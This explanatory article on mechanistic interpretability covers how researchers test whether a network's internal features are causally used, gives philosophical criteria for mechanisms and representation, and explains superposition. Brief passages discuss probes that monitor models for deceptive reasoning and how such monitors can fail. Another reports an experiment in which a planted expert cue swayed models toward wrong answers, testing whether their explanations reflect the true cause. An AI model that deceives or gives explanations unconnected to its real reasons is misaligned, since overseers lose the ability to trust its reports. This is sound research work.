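# Which internal features of a neural network are causally used: tests, superposition and units with several functions

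## What a feature is, and why being present is not the same as being used

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. These steps use millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are good. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network's internal computation produces its output. Much of the work concerns features, which are internal quantities that seem to stand for something recognisable, such as the language of a text, the gender of a sentence's subject or the presence of fur in a photograph. Researchers can find many features, but it is harder to establish which ones the network uses, because its internal activity carries a lot of information that doesn't affect the output.

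### Layers, directions and the residual stream

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. The list a layer produces for one input is called an activation vector, and each position in the list is a neuron. A neuron in the next layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and usually passes the total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative totals with zero. If a weight is zero, the number it multiplies does not affect that neuron.

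Two numbers fix a point on a sheet of paper, and a thousand numbers fix a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction is a line through that space, and it doesn't have to run along any one neuron's axis. The dot product measures how far an activation vector extends along a direction. We compute it by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose a layer has two neurons and positive sentiment lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A glowing film review produces the activation vector (3, 4), so its sentiment reading is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A bus timetable produces (4, −3), so its reading is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. Ranking the two texts by the first neuron alone would put the timetable above the review, because that neuron's activation is 4 for the timetable and 3 for the review.

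A neuron in the next layer also computes a dot product before it applies its simple function. If its incoming weights are 0.6 and 0.8, it computes the same dot product the researcher uses to measure sentiment. Finding the direction does not show whether the network contains any such weights.

Most language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep an activation vector for each token. A transformer layer has an attention part, which moves information from one token to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither part overwrites the vector it receives. Each adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel between layers. Leaving aside some rescaling,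 the stream after layer *n* is

h(n) = h(0) + [attention(1) + MLP(1)] + … + [attention(n) + MLP(n)]

where h(0) is the embedding, the vector with which the model starts for that token. If the embedding is (1, 0), the first attention part adds (0, 2) and the first MLP adds (2, 2), the stream then holds (3, 4).

Because layers only add to the stream, information stays in it until a later layer cancels it by writing the opposite value. A property of a word can therefore remain readable all the way to the last layer even if only an early layer used it, or no layer did. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the stream as rich and redundant compared with the model's output. The additive design also means that the stream's individual coordinates have no special status. If you rotated the whole space, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, the model would behave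 identically with entirely different numbers in each position. This does not work inside an MLP, because the simple function acts on each neuron separately, so there is more reason to expect a single neuron there to mean something.

### The senses of "feature"

The word "feature" has no settled meaning in this literature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, list four meanings within mechanistic interpretability. A feature may be a neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, or a node in a circuit. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct activation vectors from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out a computation.

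All of those are parts of the network or of a description of it, but researchers also use "feature" to mean a property of the input. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, which shaped much of the later usage, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions of this kind. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which includes arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes anything a network has discovered and people have not, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps to predict how a protein folds. Elhage and colleagues tentatively chose the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and they acknowledged that it was slightly circular.

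The same paper also calls curve detectors features, although a curve detector is part of a network and a curve is part of a picture. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2024) collected similar slips and proposed fixing them with a distinction from the philosophy of mind between vehicle and content. The vehicle is the internal state that represents something, and the content is the property it represents. On a map, the printed line is the vehicle and the coast is the content. In the example above, the direction (0.6, 0.8) is the vehicle and positive sentiment is the content. This distinction lets us ask what a network represents separately from which part of it does the representing, and the two questions may need different methods.

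The distinction between vehicles and their content also matters for testing, since only vehicles take part in the computation. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), vehicles causally affect one another and eventually produce the behaviour, while their content helps us make sense of what they do. An experimenter therefore can't change "gender" in a network directly, only some numbers that supposedly stand for it.

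From here on, "feature" means the vehicle, an internal variable that someone proposes as standing for a property. It may be carried by a neuron, a direction or a subspace (a set of several dimensions). Researchers disagree about what the term should require. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count a structure as a feature only if its activity both predicts the property and is causally relevant to it. Joshi and colleagues count any subspace as a feature and leave its meaning to be settled by further evidence. This section uses the looser definition because "unused feature" is a contradiction in terms under the stricter one, which makes the problem hard to state.

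### Information present and information used

Consider an invented network that reads the start of a sentence, such as "The queens", and chooses between "sleep" and "sleeps". Its middle layer has two neurons. The number neuron is +1 for a plural subject and −1 for a singular one. The gender neuron is +1 for a female subject and −1 for a male one, and it is never wrong. The output is

2 × number + 0 × gender

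and the network picks "sleep" when the result is positive and "sleeps" when it is negative. Now a researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activation vectors, to recover the subject's gender from this layer. It scores 100 per cent. But the gender neuron has no outgoing weight, and the network makes no use of it whatever.

More data or a better probe would not show whether the network uses a property. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) treats use as one of three criteria for representation and divides a network at the activation vector into an upstream part that produces the vector and a downstream part that turns it into an output. A probe's score depends only on what the upstream part produces, so replacing every downstream weight with a random number would not change it. The probe's success is at most indirect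 evidence of use. Training favours whatever reduces error, so a quantity that the upstream layers take several steps to compute probably serves some purpose. Even this argument is weak for a property that the network can simply carry along from the input words.

What would settle the matter is an intervention. The researcher runs the network, sets one internal value to something else, and lets the rest of the computation proceed from there. For "The queens" both neurons stand at +1 and the output is 2. Set the gender neuron to −1 and the output is still 2. Set the number neuron to −1 instead and the output becomes −2, so the network now writes "sleeps". Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, write the size of such an effect as

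IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

Here x is the input, m is the output measurement, z is the internal variable, z₁ is its natural value and z₂ is the value that the researcher imposes. The "do" means that the researcher sets the value rather than just observing it. The indirect effect, IE, is 4 for the number neuron and 0 for the gender neuron. The imposed value may be zero, an average over many inputs or the value from another input. In a larger network, this choice can change whether a variable appears to be used, and an inert neuron can produce a false positive when a researcher alters it together with others.

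Joshi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a safety-relevant behaviour, a language model's refusal of harmful requests. Suppose a layer's activation vector predicts very well whether the model will refuse. The layer may drive the refusal, or an earlier layer may compute something else that affects both the vector and the refusal by separate routes. If a researcher overwrites the vector and refusals become more frequent, the second explanation alone cannot account for the result. The result covers only the prompts tested, and does not establish that this is the only mechanism of refusal or that it would work against a new way of tricking the model.

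Trained networks are seldom as clean as the invented one. The nearest real case is in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). Closing a bracket correctly requires identifying the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Probes could read two other quantities from the residual stream, the number of open brackets (depth) and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy on the harder versions of the task. Removing a small subspace that carried distance had almost no effect on accuracy, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size did substantial damage. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner reduced accuracy on widely separated pairs by about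 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link.

Further interventions, inside the attention mechanism, suggested that the model uses the depth and distance directions to compute where to attend, so they may not be another case like the gender neuron. The models can do without the directions that the probes found, but this doesn't show that the directions are unused. The models are also tiny, and the task depends on retrieving a single item, which may favour a clear-cut result. However, Sharma and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a model that they trained on template English sentences, where the verb has to agree with its subject. Blocking the link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs.

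Larger models can contain a correct answer internally and still give a wrong one. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in about 74 per cent of the trials that the model had got wrong, 37 times the rate expected by chance. The final layer may have encoded the answer in a form that a purpose-built classifier can decode but the model's output weights cannot.

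A probe may also miss a feature that the network uses, because it is the wrong probe. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites an experiment by Nadaf on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, a vector steered the output even though three different ways of decoding the answer had all failed. These cases are few, but they show that a state can matter even when a given probe finds nothing in it.

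### Why the units are hard to find, and why it matters

Unlike the neurons in the invented network, real neurons don't come with labels, and many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. A leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not all at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues stress that this remains a hypothesis for large language models.

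In both cases, the result of a simple intervention is harder to interpret. If one neuron responds to both female subjects and legal vocabulary, setting it to zero disturbs both, so a change in the output does not show which one mattered. If features lie along overlapping directions, the researcher has to find the right direction before testing it, and altering one feature also changes the measured values of the features it overlaps with. If the intervention has no effect, the network may not use the property, or the researcher may have changed the wrong thing.

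Developers face this problem when they monitor a model's internals. A probe for deceptive reasoning might respond to deception, or to something that merely accompanied deception in the probe's training examples, such as the topic of the conversation. Barez and colleagues hold that targeted interventions are needed to tell whether such a detection is a false alarm. Philosophers have made a similar point about attempts to read a model's "beliefs". According to Williams and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann argued that a state which carries information about truth is not a belief unless the system uses it to drive fitting behaviour. A monitor can work for a while with a correlate that the model does not use, since it needs only a reliable signal. But nothing in the model's computation links that signal to the behaviour, so the correlation may fail on unfamiliar inputs or after further training.

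Whether a feature is used matters more when editing a model. Suppose a hiring model holds two copies of an applicant's gender, one that influences its recommendations and one that influences nothing. If a developer deletes only the unused copy, the probe on that copy will fail, as intended, but the recommendations will be just as biased as before. Barez and colleagues point out that even editing the right target can fail, partly because later components of a network can compensate for the loss of an earlier one.

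## What must be shown before a feature counts as part of the mechanism

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in a language model whose value is high when the subject of a sentence is plural, and calls it a "the subject is plural" feature. Setting the feature to its singular value makes the model continue "The queens" with "sleeps" instead of "sleep". This shows that the feature can affect the verb, but it may represent something other than number, the model may not rely on it without intervention, or it may have a different function in other sentences. Philosophers of science have developed criteria for when something counts as part of a mechanism, mostly with brains and cells in mind, and these can also serve as a standard of proof for neural networks.

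### What makes something a cause

The usual starting point is interventionism, an account of causation that the philosopher James Woodward set out in 2003. *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* (Baumgartner and Gebharter, 2016) reproduces its central definition. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all other variables in the set stay fixed.

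An intervention in this sense must take control of X, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and it must be independent of anything else that affects Y by such a route. Replacing "queens" with "queen" in the prompt is therefore not an intervention on the plural feature with respect to the verb. It changes the feature, but it also changes other things the model computes from that word, and some of these may affect the verb separately. Overwriting the feature's value inside the model comes much closer to an intervention, provided the overwritten direction carries nothing else that affects the verb.

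The word "some" makes this test easy to pass. One value on one prompt is enough, and in a large model almost any neuron will change the output probabilities if a researcher sets it to an enormous value. Woodward later described three properties that come in degrees and help to rank the many relations that pass.

A causal relation is stable to the extent that it still holds when background conditions change. If the plural feature controls the verb in "The queens sleep" but not in "The queens who met the king sleep", the relation is real but not very stable.

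A cause can be specific in two senses. In the first, different values of the cause produce correspondingly different effects. A radio's tuning dial is specific in this sense because turning it changes which station plays, whereas the power switch only controls whether the radio plays at all. In the second sense, a cause is specific if it has few effects besides the one in question. The plural feature is specific in both senses if its singular and plural values produce singular and plural verbs and changing it does not affect the topic or tense. If setting a neuron to zero turns the sentence into gibberish, the neuron is not a specific cause of the verb, even though it affects the verb.

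Proportionality concerns how much detail we use to describe the cause. "The subject is *queens*" is too detailed an explanation of why the model wrote "sleep", because "kings" would have had the same result. "The subject is a noun" is not detailed enough, because a singular noun would have led to "sleeps". "The subject is plural" has the right amount of detail, because the verb form changes exactly when the subject's number does.

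Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that such standards do not reliably select the right level, because they favour explanations that are either too low-level or so high-level that they are almost empty. In the plural example, we could define a variable as "the network is in one of the states that lead it to write *sleep*". This variable changes exactly when the verb does, but explains nothing. Proportionality is therefore useful for comparing descriptions only after another criterion has limited the candidates. For a network, one sensible limit is that the researcher must be able to locate and set the variable without first looking at the output.

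### What makes a cause a component

Many causes of a behaviour are not parts of the mechanism that produces it. Since about 2000, philosophers often called the new mechanists have tried to explain the difference. *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited* (Craver, Glennan and Povich, 2021) defines a mechanism as a collection of entities whose activities and interactions are organised so that they are responsible for some phenomenon. Its example is a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, networks of other neurons pass it on, and motor neurons make the muscles contract.

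A mechanism is always for a particular phenomenon, such as a worm's backing up or feeding, and not for the worm as a whole. Likewise, a researcher who claims that the plural feature is part of a mechanism in a language model has to name the phenomenon, such as the agreement of present-tense verbs with their subjects. The feature may belong to that mechanism but not to the one for choosing a tense.

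The definition extends fairly easily to trained networks. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, recommend studying complex AI systems as biologists study organisms, and they allow a component to be a neuron, a circuit or a distributed pattern. They illustrate the benefit with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. CLIP classified an apple as a phone when the apple had a paper label reading "phone" stuck on it, an error that ordinary reliability testing had not predicted. Researchers could explain the error once they had found neurons in CLIP that responded both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

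To tell components from other causes, Carl Craver proposed in 2007 that part and whole should be mutually manipulable. Three conditions are together sufficient for an entity's activity to be a component of a larger process:

- the entity is a part of the system;
- some change to the entity's activity changes the process;
- some change to the process changes the entity's activity.

Neuroscientists test the second condition "bottom-up", by stimulating or silencing cells and watching the behaviour. They test the third "top-down", by starting the behaviour and recording from the cells. For the plural feature, we can overwrite the feature and observe the verb (bottom-up), and give the model singular and plural subjects and observe the feature (top-down).

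Each experiment can rule out a feature that wrongly passes the other. The gender neuron in the previous section's invented network responds whenever the input contains a subject, so it passes the top-down experiment, but it fails the bottom-up one because overwriting it never changes the verb. A second hypothetical neuron always has the value 1, and later layers need it to produce any sensible text. Setting it to zero ruins the verb along with everything else, so it passes the bottom-up experiment, but it fails the top-down one because its value is the same for every input.

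Craver's wording counts a part as irrelevant if neither manipulation is possible, but doesn't settle the case where only one is. Baumgartner and Gebharter read the account more strictly and require both manipulations to be possible for a part to count as a component. They also point out that irrelevance is much harder to establish than relevance, because it means that no possible intervention would have an effect. We can prove that the gender neuron is irrelevant because its outgoing weight is zero. In a real model, where nearly everything connects to nearly everything, a researcher can usually only try many interventions and report that none had an effect.

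### The objection to intervening on a whole

The top-down condition conflicts with Woodward's theory of causation, on which Craver built it. What a whole does consists in what its parts do, so it can't change unless some of its parts change. Suppose we intervene on the model's agreement behaviour to see whether the plural feature responds. If the feature is a component, changing the behaviour partly consists in changing the feature, so we haven't changed the feature by way of the behaviour. Under Woodward's definition, an intervention on the behaviour must affect the feature only through the behaviour. Philosophers call an intervention fat-handed when it changes the effect by another route.

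Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that mutual manipulability has one of two unwelcome results. If we insist on proper interventions, nothing satisfies the top-down condition, so nothing is a component of anything. If we count the manipulation anyway, being a component turns out to be a kind of causation, and most mechanists deny that a process causes its own parts. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest treating fat-handedness as a clue. If part and whole are mutually manipulable, and every way of changing the whole also changes its parts directly, the best explanation is that the part is a component. This inference is indirect evidence, not an experimental demonstration.

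Craver and colleagues responded by redescribing the experiments. They now picture the phenomenon as a process from an input to an output, such as from the touch on the worm's head to its movement backwards. In the top-down experiment, the researcher sets the input and observes the component. In the bottom-up experiment, the researcher sets the component and observes the output. Both effects are ordinary causation between separate things, and nobody has to intervene on the whole. Being a component then means lying on a causal path from the input to the output, or "causal betweenness". Harinen's *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness* (2014) had already proposed a similar idea.

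The revised account also requires the two experiments to match. Suppose, for example, that a neuron's value x is −1 for singular subjects and +1 for plural ones, and that the next layer computes max(0, x − 10). The input changes the neuron, and setting the neuron to 50 changes the output because the next layer then computes 40 instead of 0. But the neuron contributes nothing when the network runs normally, because x never exceeds 10. The effect disappears if the researcher sets the neuron only to values it takes when the network processes real subjects.

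The philosophical dispute continues. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, call the criticism of the original account decisive and also criticise the account that replaced it. Craver and colleagues deny that there can be causation between a whole and its parts, whereas Woodward, in *Downward Causation and Levels*, defends causation from higher levels to lower ones. This dispute has little bearing on how to experiment on a neural network, where it is easy to set the input, overwrite a component and record the output. The useful requirements are to fix the phenomenon in advance, run the experiment in both directions and use matching values.

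### What makes a component a representation of number

A feature could meet all of these requirements without representing grammatical number. It might respond to a final *s* in the subject, which would work for "queens" but fail for "children". Harding's three criteria (information, use and misrepresentation) concern the property a component represents, and each comes with a test.

The information criterion requires the activation vectors to carry information about the property. In symbols,

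I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where Z is the subject's number, h is the activation vector, H(Z) is the uncertainty about number before we look at the vector and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. If half the subjects are plural, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can never be lower than the remaining uncertainty. A probe with an average error of 0.1 bits on new sentences therefore shows that the vectors carry at least 0.9 bits about number. So the test is simply whether someone can train a successful probe.

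The use criterion requires the model to use that information for the task. Harding tests this by removing the information about number, leaving the rest of the vector alone and checking whether the output gets worse. Nobody knows in what form the later layers read number, so Harding uses probes as stand-ins for those layers. The intervention must make every plausible probe for number less certain (plausible could mean, for instance, linear and no larger than necessary). It must also leave the predictions of probes for other properties roughly unchanged. Otherwise, removing number might also scramble the model's analysis of which word is the subject, and the verb would go wrong for that reason.

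The output must also get worse "in an expected way". Suppose that after "the man with the children" a model gives 99 per cent of its probability to "is" and 1 per cent to "are". If removing the feature for number changes this to 50 per cent each, the model has lost the ability to choose between them. If the model instead switches to 99 per cent "was" and 1 per cent "were", it still prefers the singular, so the result is no evidence that it used the feature for number. Harding adds that an effect where number can't matter is a warning sign. In "Yesterday the queens slept", the verb would be the same if the subject were singular, so if the intervention makes "slept" less likely, it has probably disturbed something else.

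The misrepresentation criterion requires that the vector can be wrong about the property. Suppose a model continues "The key to the cabinets" with "are". One explanation is that "cabinets" has pushed the feature to its plural value. To test this, the researcher sets the feature to singular, the correct value, and changes nothing else. If the model then writes "is", the feature had misrepresented the subject. If the model still writes "are", the mistake probably arose elsewhere, for example because later layers ignored a correct value.

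Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, accepts the information criterion and much of the use criterion but rejects the third. Harding includes it on the grounds that representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that the outcome depends on how a system uses the representation, not only on its accuracy. Someone who consistently holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost, and someone whose map is right only about the highways will do perfectly well on the highways.

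This argument weakens Harding's reason for the criterion more than the criterion. The criterion requires only that error be possible in principle, and Harding grants that errors usually but not always harm performance. The test is also worth keeping because it separates a wrong value in the feature from a right value that the model fails to use, and these faults need different repairs. Neither philosopher claims to define representation. Harding calls the criteria building blocks. Yetman offers four conditions that are sufficient together but may not be necessary: the state carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

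Yetman also objects that Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from any point in the city to any other, and a representation of number should likewise help to explain verbs, pronouns and answers to "how many?". Under Harding's criteria, a researcher could say only that the model represents number for choosing verbs. But an experiment on verbs can't show more than that. Yetman is right that the broader claim is more interesting and explains more, though it needs experiments on the other tasks.

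### A ladder of claims

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses lessons from neuroscience to propose principles for studying artificial networks. Several of these principles separate a weaker claim from a stronger one that researchers tend to confuse with it. The claims are listed below from weakest to strongest, as they apply to the plural feature.

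| Claim | What it means for the plural feature | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | The subject's number is readable from the activation vector | A simple probe succeeds on new sentences |
| Used | The verb depends on the feature | Changing the feature changes the verb as predicted, and by more than a matched control does |
| Definite role | The feature records the subject's number for later steps | Interventions for which rival roles predict different results |
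| Place in an organisation | The feature receives number from the noun and passes it to the parts that choose the verb | Interventions on several components and the links between them, with measurements in between |
| Stable | The same account holds for other sentences, tasks and training runs | Repetition under conditions in which the account could fail |

At every level, results also depend on the method of measurement. For example, the apparent effect of replacing an activation can vary with how the researcher corrupts the input and scores the output. The choice of unit, such as a single neuron, is itself a hypothesis at every level too. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still decode task variables from the population after excluding the neurons that individually responded to them. Someone who finds a "plural neuron" should therefore check whether the remaining neurons also carry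 information about grammatical number.

The most familiar step is from showing that a feature can be decoded to showing that the network uses it. In human vision, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Intervening on the feature is the natural next step, but *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how easily an intervention can mislead. The experiments tested whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. This cue made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In the strongest case, Eftekharizadeh found a direction that predicted very accurately which option the cue had named.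 Editing the activations along this direction while the model was explaining its answer had a clearly larger effect than editing along a random direction with matched geometry.

Most researchers would have been satisfied with that comparison. But Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by the same procedure after scrambling the cue labels, so that it could not reflect which option the cue had named. Editing along this direction reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect. The appropriate measure is the difference

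specificity = Δ(target) − Δ(control)

where Δ is the size of the effect. For the plural feature, the control would be a direction fitted after shuffling the labels "singular" and "plural" among the training sentences. The researcher should also check that both edits change the activations by similar amounts. A fourth model did pass the test on one measure, but the edits there were of unequal size, so the result is hard to interpret. A failure is not proof of absence either. It means that this intervention, at this place and strength, did not establish use.

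Researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. Joshi and colleagues sort claims using computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, which distinguishes correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened in a particular case. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method supported. The figure depends on how strictly one interprets verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely. A typical overstatement, as with refusal in the previous section, is to call a component "the" mechanism when the experiment has shown only that changing it changes the behaviour.

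Even a well-controlled effect does not establish a component's role. In an example from Hu and colleagues, briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden silencing disturbed downstream circuits, so its effect overstated the region's own contribution. In neural networks, the effect of removing a component can understate its contribution, because later components may compensate. To establish a role, a researcher has to say what operation the component performs and derive predictions that differ from those of a rival account. The plural feature might record the subject's number, or it might only raise the scores of verbs without a final *s*. On either account, setting it to singular should change "sleep" to "sleeps". But after "The queens admired", the same change should affect the choice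 between "themselves" and "herself" only if the feature records number.

To establish a mechanism, we need to know how its components depend on one another as well as what each one does. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity recovered soon afterwards. When they silenced both halves, it did not recover before the delay ended. Evidently, either half can maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which no experiment on a single half would have revealed. If a model stores whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural in two places, a researcher likewise has to change them separately and then together, and measure each one after changing the other.

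The highest requirement is stability, in Woodward's sense and with the generality that Yetman asks for. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay much the same across training and model sizes while its components change. Separately trained sparse autoencoders can also find different individual features that occupy the same subspaces. The "plural direction" might thus differ between training runs even though every run produces a small subspace that carries grammatical number. In that case, the researcher chose the wrong unit at the start and has to repeat the earlier tests on the subspace. Hu and colleagues therefore present their principles as a cycle that a researcher may enter at any point, not as a checklist. They support these principles mainly with parallels from neuroscience and have not tested whether following them leads to better explanations.

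## Superposition: how more features than neurons fit in one layer

If every feature had its own neuron, choosing which unit to test would be easy. But a layer with 1,000 neurons could then hold at most 1,000 features, and language seems to need far more. Superposition lets a layer hold more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions. The overlap causes interference, meaning that an active feature also changes the readings of others.

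### Why there is room for extra features

In a space of *m* dimensions, at most *m* directions can be at right angles to one another, but many more fit if the angles only have to be close to 90 degrees. The overlap of two directions is their dot product after we scale both to length 1. It is 0 for directions at right angles, 1 for identical directions and −1 for opposite ones. The squared overlap of two random directions averages 1/*m*, so a typical overlap is about 0.7 in a plane but only 0.03 in 1,000 dimensions. If we allow overlaps up to some fixed size, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with *m*.

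Some overlap is unavoidable. According to Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, the largest overlap among *n* directions in *m* dimensions is at least

√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, this comes to 0.03.

These overlaps do more harm when more features are active at once. Suppose each active feature adds its direction, with a value of 1, to the activation vector. The reading of an inactive feature is then the sum of its overlaps with the active ones. If ten features with random directions are active in 1,000 dimensions, their overlaps partly cancel, and the sum is typically about √(10/1,000) = 0.1, which is easy to distinguish from 1. If 1,000 features are active, the sum is typically about 1, and an inactive feature can't be distinguished from an active one. The number of inactive features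 the layer could store makes little difference. Sharing dimensions therefore causes little interference when features are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input. Many properties of text are plausibly sparse, since a sentence about tax law, for example, rarely mentions knitting.

If all ten overlaps have the same sign, they don't cancel, and the false reading is about 0.3 instead of 0.1. A layer that has to handle every possible combination of *k* active features must therefore be wider than one that only has to do well on average. Shi and colleagues report a proof by Garg and colleagues that, for a single linear map to read all the features accurately, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as *k*², but only logarithmically with the number of features stored. A decoder that searches for the smallest set of features consistent with the activation vector works with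 a width of about *k* log(*n*/*k*). It is unclear whether a network could do this search, because the next layer computes only dot products followed by a simple function.

### The toy model of 2022

These calculations show that superposition is possible, not that training produces it. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated that it can, using a network small enough to inspect completely. The network receives *n* feature values, compresses them into *m* hidden dimensions and tries to rebuild the original values:

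x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here *x* is the list of feature values. Each value is zero with a fixed probability, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The weight matrix W turns the *n* values into an activation vector h = Wx, and its *i*th column, Wᵢ, is the direction along which the network stores feature *i*. The transposed matrix Wᵀ then takes the dot product of *h* with each feature's direction, which gives one reading per feature. The bias *b* adds a constant to each reading, and ReLU replaces negative results with zero. Training minimises the loss

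L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance that the researchers assign to feature *i*. Because they generate *x* themselves, they know exactly what the features are, which nobody does for a language model.

In one experiment, a network with 5 hidden dimensions had to represent 20 features of decreasing importance. When the features were always active, it represented the five most important ones in a dimension each and left out the other 15. Without a ReLU, it did this at any sparsity. With a ReLU, it began to store extra features as sparsity increased, starting with the less important ones. It first stored them in pairs pointing in exactly opposite directions, and at higher sparsity it also used more complicated arrangements.

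An opposite pair stores two features in one dimension. The activation is h = x₁ − x₂, so ReLU(h) recovers the first feature and ReLU(−h) recovers the second. This fails only when both features are active and cancel each other out. Shi and colleagues calculate the average squared error for two independent on/off features that are each active with probability *p*. The error is *p* if the network stores one feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the other, and 2*p*² if it stores both as an opposite pair. With *p* = 0.05, the errors are 0.05 and 0.005. The pair has the lower error whenever *p* is below one half.

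This trick requires the ReLU. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear reader of *h* explains only half of the variation in either feature, however sparse the features are. So even if a linear probe gets a mediocre score on a feature, the next layer may be able to read that feature almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance and sparsity of two features that had to share one dimension. The network represented only the first feature, both features or only the second, and it switched abruptly between these outcomes. Small changes in the data might therefore determine whether a feature has its own direction.

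### The pentagon and feature dimensionality

To see how the features shared the available space, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions. They measured each feature's share with a quantity they called feature dimensionality:

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The numerator is the squared length of the feature's vector, which is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it doesn't. Ŵᵢ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum covers all features, including feature *i* itself. A feature at right angles to all others has a dimensionality of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The dimensionalities can't add up to more than *m*.

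The values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a geometric shape. Besides opposite pairs, the network formed triangles (2/3 of a dimension per feature), tetrahedra (3/4), pentagons (2/5) and square antiprisms (3/8). Different shapes occupied subspaces at right angles to one another, so a feature interfered only with others in its own shape.

In a pentagon, five features share two dimensions, and their directions are 72 degrees apart. Each feature has an overlap of cos 72° = 0.31 with its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 with the two features further away. If all the directions have length 1, its dimensionality is

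D = 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 1 / 2.5 = 2/5

and the five features together use up both dimensions. No other arrangement of five directions of length 1 in a plane has a smaller total of squared overlaps.

If only feature 1 is active, with a value of 1, the five dot products are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative interference, however large it is, but leaves two false readings of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes those too. The table shows the network's output with this bias for three inputs.

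| Active features | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias reduces the reading of a feature that is active alone from 1 to 0.69. Longer directions can compensate for this. If their squared length is 1.45 and the bias is −0.45, a value of 1 is read correctly as 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, but a value of 0.5 is read as only 0.28. No fixed bias gives the right reading for every value, so the trained values have to be a compromise.

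The last row shows a worse failure. When features 1 and 3 are active together, the network outputs feature 2, which is absent, instead of either of them. Sparsity makes this rare. If each feature is active on 5 per cent of inputs, as in one of the experiments that produced a pentagon, two or more are active together on only about 2 per cent of inputs.

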